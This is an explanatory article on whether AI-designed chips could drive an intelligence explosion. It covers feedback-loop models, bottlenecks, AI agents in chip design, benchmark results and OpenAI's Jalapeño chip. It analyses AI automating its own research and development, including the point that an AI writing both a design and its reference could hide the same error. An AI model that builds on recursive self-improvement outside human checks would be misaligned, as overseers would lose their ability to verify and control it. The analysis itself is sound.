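# Hardware-driven intelligence explosion: could AI-designed chips and faster accelerators drive rapid growth in AI capability?

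## How better AI could lead to better chips, and better chips to better AI

A hardware-driven intelligence explosion is a hypothetical period of rapid growth in artificial intelligence (AI) in which better computer chips cause much of the acceleration. AI systems would do a growing share of chip design, the improved chips would make stronger AI cheaper to train and faster to run, and that AI would then help design the next chips. The broader term "intelligence explosion" covers any rapid growth in AI capability that comes from AI doing the work of improving AI. No one has yet observed a hardware-driven explosion, but parts of the loop already exist. Engineers use AI in chip design, and they have used computers to design computers for decades. People disagree about how fast the loop can run and whether its gains would grow or shrink with each round.

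### Accelerators and compute

An accelerator is a chip for the arithmetic of neural networks. The best known are NVIDIA's graphics processing units (GPUs) and Google's tensor processing units (TPUs). A neural network stores what it has learned in large tables of numbers called weights, and it produces an answer by multiplying its input by one table after another. Multiplying a list of 10,000 numbers by a 10,000-by-10,000 table takes 100 million multiplications and about as many additions, and a language model performs many such steps for every token (a word or piece of a word) that it reads or writes. Most of these multiplications do not depend on one another, so thousands of small units on the chip can do them at the same time.

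Redwood, which the Californian start-up Architect Labs announced in August 2026, has the typical parts of an accelerator. Its core is a grid of engines for matrix and vector arithmetic, connected by a network on the chip, according to 凤凰网's Chinese news report *一颗完全由AI设计的芯片，全球首款* (2026). The engines are useful only while data reaches them. In the Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) warn that as models grow, moving data between memory and arithmetic units, or between chips, can take longer than the arithmetic itself.

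Compute is computing power, measured in FLOP (single arithmetic operations) or FLOP per second. AI developers use it for training and inference. During training, the network processes a huge body of examples, and after each batch the training program adjusts the network's weights to improve its answers. A large training run can last three months or more. Inference is running the finished model. It takes far less compute per token than training, but every question from every user requires more compute. Developers can use extra compute in training to produce a more capable model, or at inference to run more copies of the model, return replies faster or let it reason longer about each problem.

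When AI does research, its labour comes from inference, as *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) states explicitly. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) estimate that OpenAI has enough inference compute for about ten trillion tokens a day. On a set of AI research tasks, models produced about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, which Chan and colleagues treat as one researcher's working day. At that rate, OpenAI's compute could supply the equivalent of 20 million researchers, give or take a factor of ten. This figure is only a potential workforce, because it assumes that expert-quality AI would cost no more to run than today's models and that OpenAI would devote all of its capacity to research. Accelerators with twice the throughput at the same price would double that workforce without any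 change to the model.

### Good's argument and the speed explosion

The idea of AI improving AI is older than this equipment. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) imagined a machine that far surpasses every human in all intellectual activities. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design a better one, and its successors would do the same, leading to an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind.

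The British mathematician I. J. Good treated the machine and its program as one thing. He expected the first ultraintelligent machine to contain "vast artificial neural circuitry", which is a guess about hardware. Modern neural networks are programs that run on general-purpose accelerators, so designing a better machine has split into two jobs, improving the software and improving the chips, and different people do each.

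Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, distinguishes Good's intelligence explosion from a "speed explosion" driven by faster hardware, an idea he traces to a 1985 article by the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff. Suppose AI systems need two years to double the speed of processors, and they run on the processors they design. After the first doubling they would think twice as fast and finish the next in one year, then in six months, then in three. These intervals add up to four years (2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + ...), by which time speed would have passed every finite level. Because the designers never have to become more intelligent, Chalmers treats the two explosions as logically independent.

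Chalmers does not expect infinite speed, and *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) lists three things that would break the series. Past gains in chips needed ever more researchers and capital, physics limits how far chips can improve, and manufacturers need time to bring each faster generation into production, especially when it depends on a new method. Production time would become a limit first, because a designer who thinks a thousand times faster still waits just as long for the factory to make the chips.

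### Three loops

*Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025), from the Oxford research institute Forethought, groups the feedback loops that could lead to an intelligence explosion into three types, according to what the AI improves.

In the software loop, AI improves algorithms, training data and methods for getting more out of a finished model, which produces better AI on the same chips. Researchers and engineers at AI companies such as OpenAI do this work today.

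In the chip technology loop, AI does the research and design that make each chip better, while the number of factories stays the same. Several firms share that work now. NVIDIA designs accelerators, TSMC in Taiwan develops manufacturing processes and makes chips for other companies, and ASML in the Netherlands builds the machines that print circuit patterns on silicon with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light.

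In the chip production loop, AI and robots would increase the number of chips by mining the raw materials and by building and running the fabs (chip factories). The extra chips would be used to train AI that designs better robots. Mining, construction and chipmaking now require miners, construction crews, equipment makers and fab technicians in many countries.

The three authors expect AI to take over software work first, then chip technology, then chip production. Software work happens entirely on computers, and AI companies can observe their own staff and generate their own training data. Software improvements also take effect soonest, since a new model takes about three months to train while a new chip takes many months to reach users. Chip research is mental work too, but people learn much of it through apprenticeship at firms that are not AI companies. Its tasks are more varied than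 those in software, and often only a physical experiment can show whether an idea works. Chip production needs capable robots, and robotics has been one of the slower parts of AI.

Events since March 2025 fit the start of that order. Chan and colleagues cite figures from Anthropic, where AI's share of approved code rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80 percent in May 2026. The share of the company's research and development that AI completed with only high-level supervision rose from 1 to 26 percent between March and August 2026. Anthropic measured these figures itself, but the upward trend is hard to doubt.

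Where chip technology falls in this order is less certain, because the category covers very different jobs. Forethought's appendix notes that a fab can often start printing a new chip design without delay, whereas an improved EUV machine must first be built and installed. The jobs also differ in how easily AI can learn them. Chip designers describe a circuit in register-transfer-level code (RTL), which states what the circuit computes and stores on each clock cycle, and simulators can test that code before any chip is made. The reasons for expecting a lag therefore apply fully to ASML's optics and TSMC's process chemistry, but much less to the design of an accelerator's logic. Design could follow soon after software, with the rest of chip technology years behind.

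Investors hope for something like this. Peddie reports in *AI firm uses AI to speed up chip design* that two former Google researchers founded Ricursive Intelligence in 2025 to have AI design the chips that train AI. By January 2026, the company had raised $335 million with fewer than ten employees. Peddie also reports critics' objection that self-improvement has so far worked only for narrow tasks.

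### When an explosion counts as hardware-driven

Forethought names three kinds of intelligence explosion after the feedback loops that drive them. A software explosion needs only the software loop. An "AI-technology" explosion adds chip technology, and a "full-stack" explosion also adds robots and new fabs. An AI-technology or full-stack explosion is hardware-driven if better chips cause much of the acceleration.

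One way to tell a hardware-driven intelligence explosion from a software-driven one is to imagine that the world's stock of accelerators stays fixed while AI researchers, both human and artificial, keep working. If progress continues to speed up, software is driving it. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* defines a software-driven explosion this way, as AI progress that accelerates even with no growth in compute or human researchers. If progress slows until better chips arrive, hardware was driving much of it.

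By that standard, better chips play a minor role today. Researchers combine hardware and software progress into effective compute, which is compute multiplied by the efficiency of the software that uses it. Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective compute grows roughly tenfold a year, with compute per dollar growing by a factor of about 1.5, spending on hardware by 2.5 and algorithmic efficiency by three. Because these factors multiply, their contributions are best compared on a logarithmic scale, where better hardware per dollar accounts for about a sixth of the growth. That share would have to rise a good deal for hardware to drive an intelligence explosion.

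Growth in compute from higher spending is often confused with growth from better chips. An AI company can double its compute by buying twice as many accelerators of the same design. The hardware loop in 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* runs largely through spending. Companies earn revenue from AI, buy chips with it, and use the chips to run more AI. This is a real feedback loop, but it could run even if AI did no chip design. The chip technology loop includes only gains from AI's own work on chips.

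How much the software loop can do by itself depends on whether thinking can substitute for compute in AI research, which is unsettled. Whitfill and Wu (2025) explain in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* that the case for a bottleneck rests on the two being complements, meaning that more of one is worth little without more of the other. In that case, a million AI researchers sharing a fixed stock of accelerators would spend most of their time waiting to use them. If the two are substitutes, better ideas and cleverer small-scale tests can replace large experiments. Chan and colleagues judge the evidence mixed, because nobody outside the companies knows whether the experiments that matter must grow along with the largest training runs.

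If compute tightly limits software progress, the software loop stalls early, and AI then improves only as fast as the slow chip technology loop allows. If the limit is loose, software may use up its easiest gains before the first chips designed by the new AI leave the fab. Forethought finds more than one outcome plausible after that. Software gains might slow after about three orders of magnitude, leaving a lull before progress in chips and factories takes over. Or they might go far enough that the resulting AI shortens the delays in chipmaking itself, and there is no noticeable lull.

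A software explosion could happen inside one American company, on accelerators it already has, but an explosion that depends on better chips also needs suppliers in Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands, so more governments could influence it.

### Once round the loop

One round begins with a specification for a new accelerator. AI agents compare ways of arranging its parts, write the RTL, run simulations to find errors and plan where the circuits will go on the silicon. Engineers approve the design and send it to the fab, a step called tape-out. The fab prints the circuits on silicon wafers. Packaging plants then join the finished chips to high-bandwidth memory, stacked memory that sits beside the accelerator and feeds it data quickly. Data-centre operators install the packages and connect them to power and cooling. AI developers can then train a stronger model, run more copies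 of the old one or run it faster, and some of that AI works on the next specification.

The tasks AI still does badly can hold up chip design. Once agents finish everything else in hours, the project's pace depends on how quickly people do the remaining work. Improvements also get harder to find. Genewein and colleagues cite an estimate that keeping chip progress on its historical path now takes about 18 times as many researchers as in the 1970s. They add that a company could run 20 times as many AI researchers within hours by moving compute from other jobs, or within weeks by installing more. That would help with the thinking, but it wouldn't speed up the experiments that chip researchers have to run on real materials.

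After tape-out, the delays are physical. Chan and colleagues mostly leave hardware out of their analysis because improving it typically depends on manufacturing and construction cycles that last years. Genewein and colleagues expect chip manufacturing to dampen self-improvement because nobody can speed it up arbitrarily. Ord estimates that one cycle of a feedback loop takes seconds when AI rewrites the software scaffold around a model, months when it improves the main stage of training, and decades when it has to find a successor to EUV lithography. Even after chips are made, shortages of memory or electricity can delay their use.

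The step from better chips to AI that improves chip design gets less attention. Most buyers of new accelerators plan to use them for something other than chip design. The companies that own the strongest AI models are mostly separate from the firms with chip expertise, so design teams have to get stronger AI through a sale or a partnership. The AI also has to improve at chip design in particular, and extra compute may improve a model's conversation more than its understanding of circuits.

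A feedback loop can be complete and still have little effect. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) gives the example of the Xerox 914 photocopier, which technically started a feedback loop in photocopier research that fizzled out almost immediately. Copying was presumably a tiny part of the engineers' work. Better chips have likewise powered better chip-design tools for decades without an explosion, while people did most of the thinking. Chan and colleagues think the difference lies in how much of the work AI takes over, because when it does more, each advance speeds up a larger part of the next round. How far the loop could then continue depends on its returns to research and how far away the physical limits are.

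The shortest loop of this kind on record so far avoids manufacturing a new chip for each round. Architect Labs runs its Redwood accelerator on a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip whose circuits engineers can reconfigure after manufacture. According to 凤凰网, AI models running on Redwood found improvements to the accelerator's own timing and low-level software. The company also says it can regenerate, recheck and redeploy the hardware within 48 hours of a change to the specification, except for runs on the complete chip, which wait for slower design tools. Both claims are the company's own. On the FPGA, Redwood runs at 250 megahertz, far below the clock rate of a modern data-centre GPU. To get the full speed of dedicated silicon, Architect Labs would have to send the design to a fab, and the next round would take months.

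## What AI agents can do in chip design today

In chip design, an AI agent is a language model that writes code, runs simulators and other engineering software, and revises its work when these tools report a problem. In 2026, agents can take a modest accelerator from a written description to a circuit on an FPGA within days or weeks. They also produce designs that pass every test they have access to but are still wrong, so how the designs are checked matters a great deal.

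### From architecture to final checks

Engineers start a chip project with the architecture, deciding how many arithmetic units the chip will have, how much memory to put near them and how data will travel between the two. They compare options with a performance model, a program that estimates speed and power before any circuit exists. Agents can take over part of this search. *Beacon* (2026) describes a team of language-model agents that choose hardware parameters for accelerators made of several chiplets (small dies in one package). The accuracy of the performance estimates limits how good the agents' choices can be.

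The next step is to write the RTL. An agent can do this directly from a specification, or it can write a C++ program and have a compiler generate the RTL, which is called high-level synthesis (HLS). A simulator then runs the design, and the results are compared with those of a reference model, a program whose output engineers already trust. In *Design Conductor 2.0*, Krishna, Krishna and Chin (2026) describe how agents at their company, Verkor, designed an encryption circuit and compared its output with that of an established software library on about 100,000 random inputs.

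Verification engineers take this comparison much further than most software teams would, because nobody can patch a circuit after manufacture. A serious bug may force a company to buy new masks, the stencils that carry a chip's pattern, and Krishna and colleagues cite an estimate of over $30 million for one set at the 2-nanometre generation. Agents now write many of the tests. Engineers judge those tests by code coverage, the share of the RTL that the tests have exercised, and functional coverage, the share of situations they have exercised from a list drawn up in advance. *VeriSegue* (2026) combines a language model with reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error) to generate tests for processors and AI accelerators. On a processor that was new to it, one-hour runs reached 24.2 percentage points more functional coverage than an earlier method, FLAME.

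Tests with full coverage can still miss bugs, because a test can run a faulty line of code without triggering the fault. For the properties it covers, formal verification avoids this problem by proving mathematically that a design meets its specification for all inputs and states, according to Harvard Edge's *Week 13* (2024), a university course blog. But the specification can also be wrong. When AI-written RTL behaves unexpectedly, the fault may lie in the code, the specification or an engineer's reading of the specification.

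Synthesis software then translates the RTL into logic gates, or into the small lookup tables of an FPGA. Companies automated this step long before language models existed, so an agent mostly runs the tool, reads its report and changes the RTL if the circuit is too large or too slow. Other software can prove that the gates behave the same way as the RTL.

Placement and routing software decides where each gate sits and how the wires run. Every signal has to arrive within its clock cycle, a condition called timing closure. For a circuit that adds and subtracts, Verkor's agents searched the tool's settings and reached 896 megahertz on an FPGA, above the 800 megahertz the engineers had requested. *NL2GDS* (2026) uses open-source tools to turn a description in ordinary language into a manufacturable layout, whereas most earlier work with language models stopped at the RTL.

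Before tape-out, final checks confirm that the layout obeys the fab's rules on width and spacing, that it matches the intended circuit, and that timing and power are within limits. *Agentic Electronic Design Automation* (2026) covers drcAgent, an agent that repairs violations of the fab's rules. This job suits an agent because the checking software shows clearly whether each repair worked.

*AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (2026) reports that one person, working evenings and weekends with a fleet of AI agents, took a small network to tape-out in five weeks, with machine-checked proofs for the layers of the system. The design went onto a community shuttle, a manufacturing run that many projects share. Large design-software companies also sell agents. *LLMs in Digital EDA* (2026) lists ChipStack, which Cadence announced in February 2026 for design and verification.

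### AlphaChip and AlphaEvolve

Google used AI for single steps of this flow some years earlier. *A graph placement methodology for fast chip design* (Mirhoseini, Goldie et al., 2021) describes a neural network trained to place macros, the large blocks on a chip such as memories. The network placed one macro at a time, and conventional software filled in the smaller cells. The reward was a score based on estimated wire length and congestion. The method took under six hours to produce layouts that the Google team judged as good as or better than those of human experts. Google later named it AlphaChip and used its layouts in several generations of TPU.

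Other specialists disputed the result. Cheng, Kahng and colleagues (2023), in *Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement*, rebuilt the method and found that a commercial tool and simulated annealing, a much older search technique, often did better. Markov (2024) argued in *Reevaluating Google's Reinforcement Learning for IC Macro Placement* that the original paper had left out data and comparisons that outsiders needed to check it. Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean (2024) replied for Google in *That Chip Has Sailed* that Cheng and colleagues had skipped AlphaChip's pre-training on earlier chips, used far less compute and stopped training too soon.

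Google has used the layouts in real TPUs, which shows they were good enough to manufacture. This is weaker evidence that they beat the best alternatives, because outsiders cannot run rival tools on Google's private designs. Goldie and Mirhoseini founded Ricursive Intelligence.

Google DeepMind used AlphaEvolve to improve RTL. In this system, language models propose changes to a program, automatic tests score each version, and the best versions become starting points for further changes. *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ et al., 2025) reports that the system removed unnecessary bits from an already heavily optimised TPU circuit for matrix multiplication. TPU designers confirmed that the new circuit was correct, and Google adopted the change for an upcoming TPU. The practical gain was small because synthesis tools independently found the same saving, but the result showed that a language model could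 safely improve production RTL if the checks were strict enough.

### An accelerator in 80 hours

Verkor's Design Conductor 2.0 covers most of the chip design process. Its first version, in December 2025, built a simple processor in about 12 hours but needed a very precise specification and reasoned poorly about architecture. The second version uses models from April 2026 and can write its own specification. In about 80 hours, it designed VerTQ, an accelerator for attention, the part of a language model that uses information from earlier text.

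While a language model writes, it keeps a key–value cache of numbers computed from every earlier token, and it rereads the cache for each new token. The cache takes up a lot of memory and also accounts for much of the traffic to and from memory, which is the bigger problem. In March 2026 Google publicised TurboQuant, a method that compresses the cache by a factor of 4.3. VerTQ compresses the cache in hardware and does the arithmetic on the compressed data. Some engineers had suspected that the first Design Conductor benefited from open-source processors in its models' training data. That objection is weaker for VerTQ, because Krishna and colleagues know of no earlier hardware for TurboQuant.

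The engineers supplied about a page of instructions, the TurboQuant papers and an existing software version. They specified the FPGA, the clock rate, the number formats and the model for the demonstration, and said the circuit did not need to handle errors. The agents explored architectures, wrote and tested the RTL, connected the design to standard software for running language models, and placed and routed the circuit. When the engineers changed the timing target after the first version, the agents restructured large parts of the circuit to meet it.

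The agents wrote extensive tests for each module and compared the results with those of Python programs. They found one real bug this way, in a unit that calculates exponentials, and replaced its formula with a more accurate one. The hardware used lower-precision numbers where it could, so its answers differed slightly from the Python results. Much of the debugging went into tracing each of these differences to confirm that it was harmless.

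VerTQ fits on its FPGA at 125 megahertz, while its area of about 5.7 square millimetres on a 16-nanometre chip is an estimate. Verkor tested the whole system only in simulation. The test covered all 36 layers of a small language model, Qwen3-4B, but with a context of only 64 tokens, because Verkor had too few simulation servers for more. It could therefore have missed faults that appear only with longer texts. Krishna and colleagues also found that human review had become the main bottleneck. Their only suggested remedy is for engineers to think through the limits on power, speed and area before the agents start. Later sections discuss how much time this could save over a whole project.

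### Working in a higher-level language

A3D starts a step earlier, from an application that already runs on ordinary computers. Nallathambi, Knight and colleagues (2026) applied *A3D* to two large scientific programs, one for molecular dynamics and one for quantum chemistry. Agents measured where each program spent its time, isolated the slow functions and recorded their inputs and outputs. They then rewrote those functions in the restricted C++ that an HLS compiler accepts, and used the recordings to check that the results had not changed.

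In one function, the agents replaced standard floating-point numbers with a fixed-point format that needs less hardware. Their first version reserved 32 bits for the whole-number part and produced an error of 10.5 percent in an energy calculation. They then cut that part to 20 bits, which left more bits for fractions, and the design passed. Across eight functions, A3D enumerated 3,216 variants without human intervention, and the compiler synthesised 1,036 of them. Success rates ranged from 5.6 percent, for a function that must access more than a dozen arrays at once, to 90.7 percent for a much simpler one.

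Much of A3D's reliability comes from how it organises the work. Nallathambi and colleagues tested the rewriting step on one function, using the same language model throughout. A single agent succeeded in 32 percent of trials (24 of 75). Splitting the job among specialist agents raised the success rate to 57.5 percent, and giving them dependable tools for mechanical edits raised it to 75 percent. When a second agent checked each specialist's work, 29 of 30 trials succeeded. The average cost per trial rose from $2.65 to $7.33, which is still small compared with the cost of an engineer's time.

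So far, the resulting hardware is less impressive than the automation that produced it. For one molecular-dynamics function, Nallathambi and colleagues compared A3D's fastest design with NVIDIA's Jetson AGX Orin, a small computer for robots and vehicles. The design took 7.85 milliseconds per run, compared with 2.1 for the Jetson, and used about the same energy. Even this comparison relies on a simulator and on power figures scaled from a 22-nanometre process to the Jetson's 8-nanometre one. A3D's circuit is tiny, so a larger version with more units working in parallel might match the Jetson's speed.

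Agents can also skip HLS and write RTL directly, which gives them more control. Ding, Zou and colleagues (2026) at UCLA compared the two approaches in *Can Agents Design Better Chips with a Higher Level Abstraction?*, using eleven tasks from language models, robotics and related fields. They gave Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol up to five one-hour rounds each per design and used hidden tests to check whether the designs were correct.

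Designs from HLS ran 2.31 times as fast as direct RTL on average. When the agents refined the compiler's RTL, the figure rose to 2.62. These are geometric means over 15 and 13 pairs of designs, with each experiment run once on FPGA tools, so the exact values could easily change. The averages leave out three tasks where Gemini produced no valid direct RTL, and including those failures would have favored HLS further.

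The HLS design for one of the robotics tasks was faster because it processed more data at once. The circuit had to sort through up to 8,192 overlapping boxes drawn by an object detector and keep the best ones. With HLS, Gemini wrote two short instructions to process 256 boxes at once, and the compiler generated the memory ports, comparison circuits and timing in 43,914 lines of code. When Gemini wrote the RTL directly, it produced 378 lines that handled 32 boxes at a time in one stage and eight in another. The HLS design needed about one-fifteenth as many clock cycles but used more than 20 times as many lookup tables. The experiment rewarded speed within a generous area limit, so a designer with less space might prefer the smaller design.

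Writing RTL directly gave the best result twice, both times with GPT-5.6 Sol on small circuits. Refining the compiler's output also helped in some cases. In one design, each element multiplied a number by both a minimum and a maximum and kept the larger product. The number's sign determines which product is larger, so Gemini changed the circuit to choose the minimum or maximum first and multiply once. This cut the number of multiplier blocks from 64 to 32.

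High-level synthesis (HLS) helped the weaker model more than the stronger one. On six tasks that both models completed both with HLS and by writing register-transfer level (RTL) code directly, the weaker model's speed-up was 40 percent of the stronger model's with direct RTL and 95 percent with HLS. The HLS compiler contains decades of human design knowledge, which agents can use without rediscovering it. Some of the agents' apparent skill in chip design is therefore skill in using good tools, and better tools will improve the agents' results.

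### Redwood

Architect Labs says its system produced Redwood in under two weeks from a specification by two human architects. According to the abstract of *Redwood* (2026), no one intervened below the level of that specification. The system generated the performance model, the RTL, the tests, the formal proofs and the low-level software, including kernels, the small programs that carry out a model's arithmetic on the chip. That breadth is unusual, and in their survey of the field, *Large Language Models for AI Infrastructure*, Shen, Huang and Dong (2026) found that no one had yet examined the link from accelerator design to kernel development.

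The company reports over 95 percent code and functional coverage for every block, and no bugs in the first version that it moved from simulation to the FPGA. Redwood runs language models on that FPGA, which rules out many gross errors. The bug count is harder to interpret because it depends on how thoroughly anyone looked for bugs. Shen and colleagues point out that a successful test is evidence only within its coverage and conditions.

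There is less evidence for the performance claim. Architect Labs projects that Redwood, if Samsung made it on an 8-nanometre process, would deliver 1.75 times the throughput of NVIDIA's Jetson Orin Nano at a little over half the power, or about 3.4 times the performance per watt. This compares a measured figure for the Jetson with an estimate for Redwood calibrated on the FPGA (Buntz 2026, *Startup Architect Labs says its AI-designed chip beats NVIDIA’s Jetson Orin Nano*). Peddie, in *Redwood tests AI-designed silicon*, calls the project "a prototype and a projection".

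Even if the projection proves accurate, some of the gain would come from Redwood's narrow purpose. It serves one request at a time on low-power devices, while a Jetson has to run many kinds of software. A human team designing for the same purpose might also beat the Jetson, and Architect Labs offers no such comparison. OpenAI's Jalapeño, designed with AI help, is a better test of performance because there are measurements of the finished chip.

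### AIChipBench: four agents and 9,136 attempts

When a company presents one finished accelerator, readers can't tell how often its agents fail. *AIChipBench* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured this over 9,136 attempts by four agents: OpenAI's Sol 5.6 and Astra 6, and Anthropic's Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1. All four ran at medium reasoning effort, so they might do better at higher settings.

The agents had to write RTL for a decoder, which produces a language model's text one token at a time. The decoders came from integer-only versions of small Qwen, Gemma and Llama models. An integer reference program fixed every rounding step, so a design's numbers had to match the program's exactly. Agents could query this program but not read its code. They had 5 to 30 hours, depending on the task, with limits on tool use and on how much text they could write. For one mid-sized decoder, a pass of tests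 and synthesis took 162 minutes, so an agent had time for fewer than five passes in a 12-hour attempt.

Once an agent submitted a design, the evaluators froze it and ran tests the agent had never seen. The tests used new weights and text, reset the circuit mid-computation and delayed the memory's responses. The evaluators rejected a design for a single mismatch. Averaged over the twelve tasks, Sol 5.6 succeeded in 61.2 percent of attempts, Opus 5.5 in 55.9 percent, Astra 6 in 49.8 percent and Fable 5.1 in 48.3 percent. Each accepted design took 24 to 31 hours of agent time, including time spent on failed attempts.

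The agent's starting point mattered a great deal. In some tasks, it adapted a working accelerator to a new model. In others, it received little more than the interfaces, which define how modules connect, and had to write the decoder itself. For Gemma 4 E4B, the accepted designs that started from little more than interfaces added about 34,300 lines of RTL. The table shows the share of attempts accepted for the four models that Wang and colleagues tested from both starting points.

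| Model | Starting from interfaces | Starting from a working accelerator |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 E4B | 26.0% | 56.3% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 32.3% | 64.6% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 32.0% | 47.7% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 39.5% | 66.4% |

Companies rarely design a chip from scratch, so the right-hand column is closer to their usual work. An AI inventing a new kind of accelerator would perform about as well as the left-hand column shows, or worse, because even in those tasks the benchmark fixed the overall structure.

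### How a wrong chip passes its tests

Most of the difficulty lay in stored state, the values a decoder keeps from one token to the next. Wang and colleagues demonstrate the problem with a small decoder that contains a deliberate fault. Modules on a chip pass data by a handshake. The sender signals that its data is valid, the receiver signals that it is ready, and data moves only in clock cycles when both signals are on. The faulty decoder saves an entry in its key–value cache as soon as its output is valid, without waiting for the receiver. If the receiver is busy, the decoder saves the same entry again on every cycle of the delay.

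At step 2 of the demonstration, the cache's entry count is four instead of two. The output is still correct, because the extra entries can affect it only when a later step reads them. At step 5, the decoder's scores for its four possible next tokens are 12, 12, −6 and −5 instead of 13, 12, −6 and −6. It still picks the right token there, and first picks a wrong one at step 6. The decoder would therefore pass a test that checked only the chosen tokens through step 5.

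An incomplete repair can make the fault even harder to detect. When Wang and colleagues protected the saved values but didn't fix the entry counter, every output in the visible tests was correct, but the counter was still wrong and the design failed four of five hidden cases. Sol 5.6 repaired the original fault properly by changing one line so that the decoder saved an entry only when the receiver accepted the output.

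Agents did far better when they could see such errors. On three of the tasks, Wang and colleagues varied what an agent was told after a failed test. When agents were told only which outputs were wrong, 144 of 384 attempts succeeded. This rose to 208 when they were warned that some stored value was wrong, and to 295 when they were told exactly which value had first gone wrong. Compared with the least detailed feedback, the most detailed raised the success rate by 25.0 to 46.9 percentage points for every agent on every task, and cut the agent time per accepted design from 13.4 hours to 6.5.

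Giving agents the exact location helped with repair more than with detection. With only the general warning, agents found the faulty state in 142 of 169 cases and repaired it in 87. With the location, they found it in 151 of 166 cases and repaired it in 123. This is encouraging for automated design because engineers can improve feedback without waiting for a stronger model. But this feedback requires a reference that specifies every stored value, and someone has to write one for each new accelerator. If an AI wrote both the reference and the design, it could make the same mistake in both.

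Designs that passed the hidden tests could also be faulty. Wang and colleagues ran 69 accepted designs on new text, alone and combined with resets, memory delays or a cache that was already partly full. Within the 32 steps that the original tests had covered, 45 of the 69 failed at least once. The designs were nearly right, since 2,123 of the 2,208 individual runs were exact. But 76 of the 85 failed runs occurred under the added conditions, which a chip in a data centre would meet routinely. In 17 of the 85, only the stored state was wrong, so a test of the same length that checked only outputs would have missed the fault. The benchmark's own reference designs passed everything, so the standard was achievable.

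Agents also succeeded less often on longer tasks. From one fixed starting design, they succeeded in 87.5 percent of attempts when the decoder had to stay exact for one step and in 39.9 percent when it had to stay exact for 16. Allowing 50 percent more time and tool use raised the 16-step success rate to 58.7 percent. Many of the 16-step failures therefore came from lack of time, and faster agents or simulators would prevent some of them.

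### Making a correct design faster

A hardware feedback loop depends most on whether agents can improve accelerators that already work. Wang and colleagues gave the agents correct designs and asked for at least 5 percent more throughput with at most 2 percent more lookup tables. Of 1,536 attempts, 569 succeeded. Another 571, more than a third, ended without a correct design. In 194 of those, the agent submitted a broken design, and in the other 377 it ran out of time or tool calls while its RTL was failing the tests. In one of these 571 attempts, Sol 5.6 began with a correct decoder that produced 3.999 tokens per second and finished with an incorrect one that produced 3.803.

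If the tests caught an error like that, a company could keep the original design and lose only the agent's time. Fable 5.1 was the most successful at improving designs, with 184 improved in 384 attempts, although it had come last at building correct ones. Multiplying each agent's success rates on the two kinds of work gives overall scores of 25.0 out of 100 for Fable 5.1, 24.5 for Sol 5.6, 16.8 for Astra 6 and 16.5 for Opus 5.5.

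Successful attempts raised throughput by a median of 12 to 17 percent, depending on the agent, and throughput per watt by an estimated 10 to 13 percent. The throughput gains were similar to the roughly 12 percent gain in the optimised versions that Wang and colleagues prepared for two of the same decoders. After placement and routing, 495 of the 569 improved designs still met the target, so most of the gains were physically realistic. Each improvement took 25 to 43 hours of agent time, including time spent on failed attempts. Every attempt started from a reference design, so it is unknown whether agents could find a second gain of that size in a design they had already improved.

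## Jalapeño: a chip designed with AI help and then measured

Jalapeño is OpenAI's first accelerator, a chip for running language models rather than training them. According to Axios' *OpenAI fires up "Jalapeño," its first homegrown AI chip* (2026), OpenAI did the core design, and Broadcom, which develops custom chips for other companies, contributed connectivity and other parts. TSMC manufactures the compute die on a 3-nanometre process. Unlike Redwood, Jalapeño is a dedicated physical chip, and outsiders have watched it run a public benchmark. It performed very well, but how much AI contributed to that result is harder to establish.

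### Nine months, 16 months or 19

OpenAI (2026) and Broadcom announced in June that the project had gone from initial design to tape-out in nine months, which they believe is a record for a high-performance chip of this kind. Shan, Xie and Nanos (2026), in *OpenAI Jalapeño*, for the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, count about 16 months from the first hiring in mid-2024 to tape-out in November 2025. Lorica (2026), in *Inside OpenAI’s First Chip*, also mentions 19 months. That would fit a podcast OpenAI (2025) published a month before tape-out, in which its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the two companies had been designing the chip for about 18 months.

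These figures can all be right because they start from different events. Nine months before tape-out was February 2025, when OpenAI had already been hiring and planning for months. Futurum Group's *Jalapeño in Nine Months* describes 18 to 24 months from concept to tape-out as fast for a leading accelerator. "Concept" is closer to the first hiring than to the start of detailed design, and counted from the first hiring, Jalapeño took 16 to 19 months, around the fast end of that range. The nine-month figure looks more impressive, at half that range or less, because it starts later. Even 16 to 19 months is quick for a team that had to hire its members along the way.

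Shan and colleagues report that engineers had worked with real silicon for three months by late August 2026, so the first chips reached OpenAI's laboratory around May. This was about six months after tape-out, a wait that AI-assisted design did not shorten.

### What the AI did

OpenAI's models helped engineers compare possible implementations, check designs and shrink the circuits that do arithmetic, according to OpenAI's *Jalapeño’s first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026). OpenAI gave numbers only for the shrinking, telling Shan and colleagues that AI had reduced the area of the matrix engines by 10 percent and the area of the vector units, which apply one operation to many numbers at once, by 8 percent. The new blocks also used less power and had better timing than the first versions, though OpenAI did not specify the voltage and temperature used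 for that comparison.

A matrix engine that is 10 percent smaller leaves room for about 11 percent more engines in the same space (1 ÷ 0.9 = 1.11). The gain for the whole chip is smaller, because memory, wiring and network circuits also take up area. The gain also depends on the phase of inference. Extra arithmetic capacity helps more while the chip processes a prompt, because it can work on many tokens at once and arithmetic limits its speed. It helps less while the chip writes the reply one token at a time, because speed then depends mostly on how fast data arrives from memory.

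Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described "massive area reductions" in components that people had already optimised on OpenAI's podcast, but said he didn't think any of the optimisations were beyond human designers. When the experts reviewed one afterwards, they usually found that it was already on their own list, behind some 20 other things, and that they would have needed another month to reach it. Close to one deadline, the team had to choose between studying what the model had found and letting it continue, and they chose to let it continue. On this account, AI mainly gave the engineers more hours of competent work before a fixed date.

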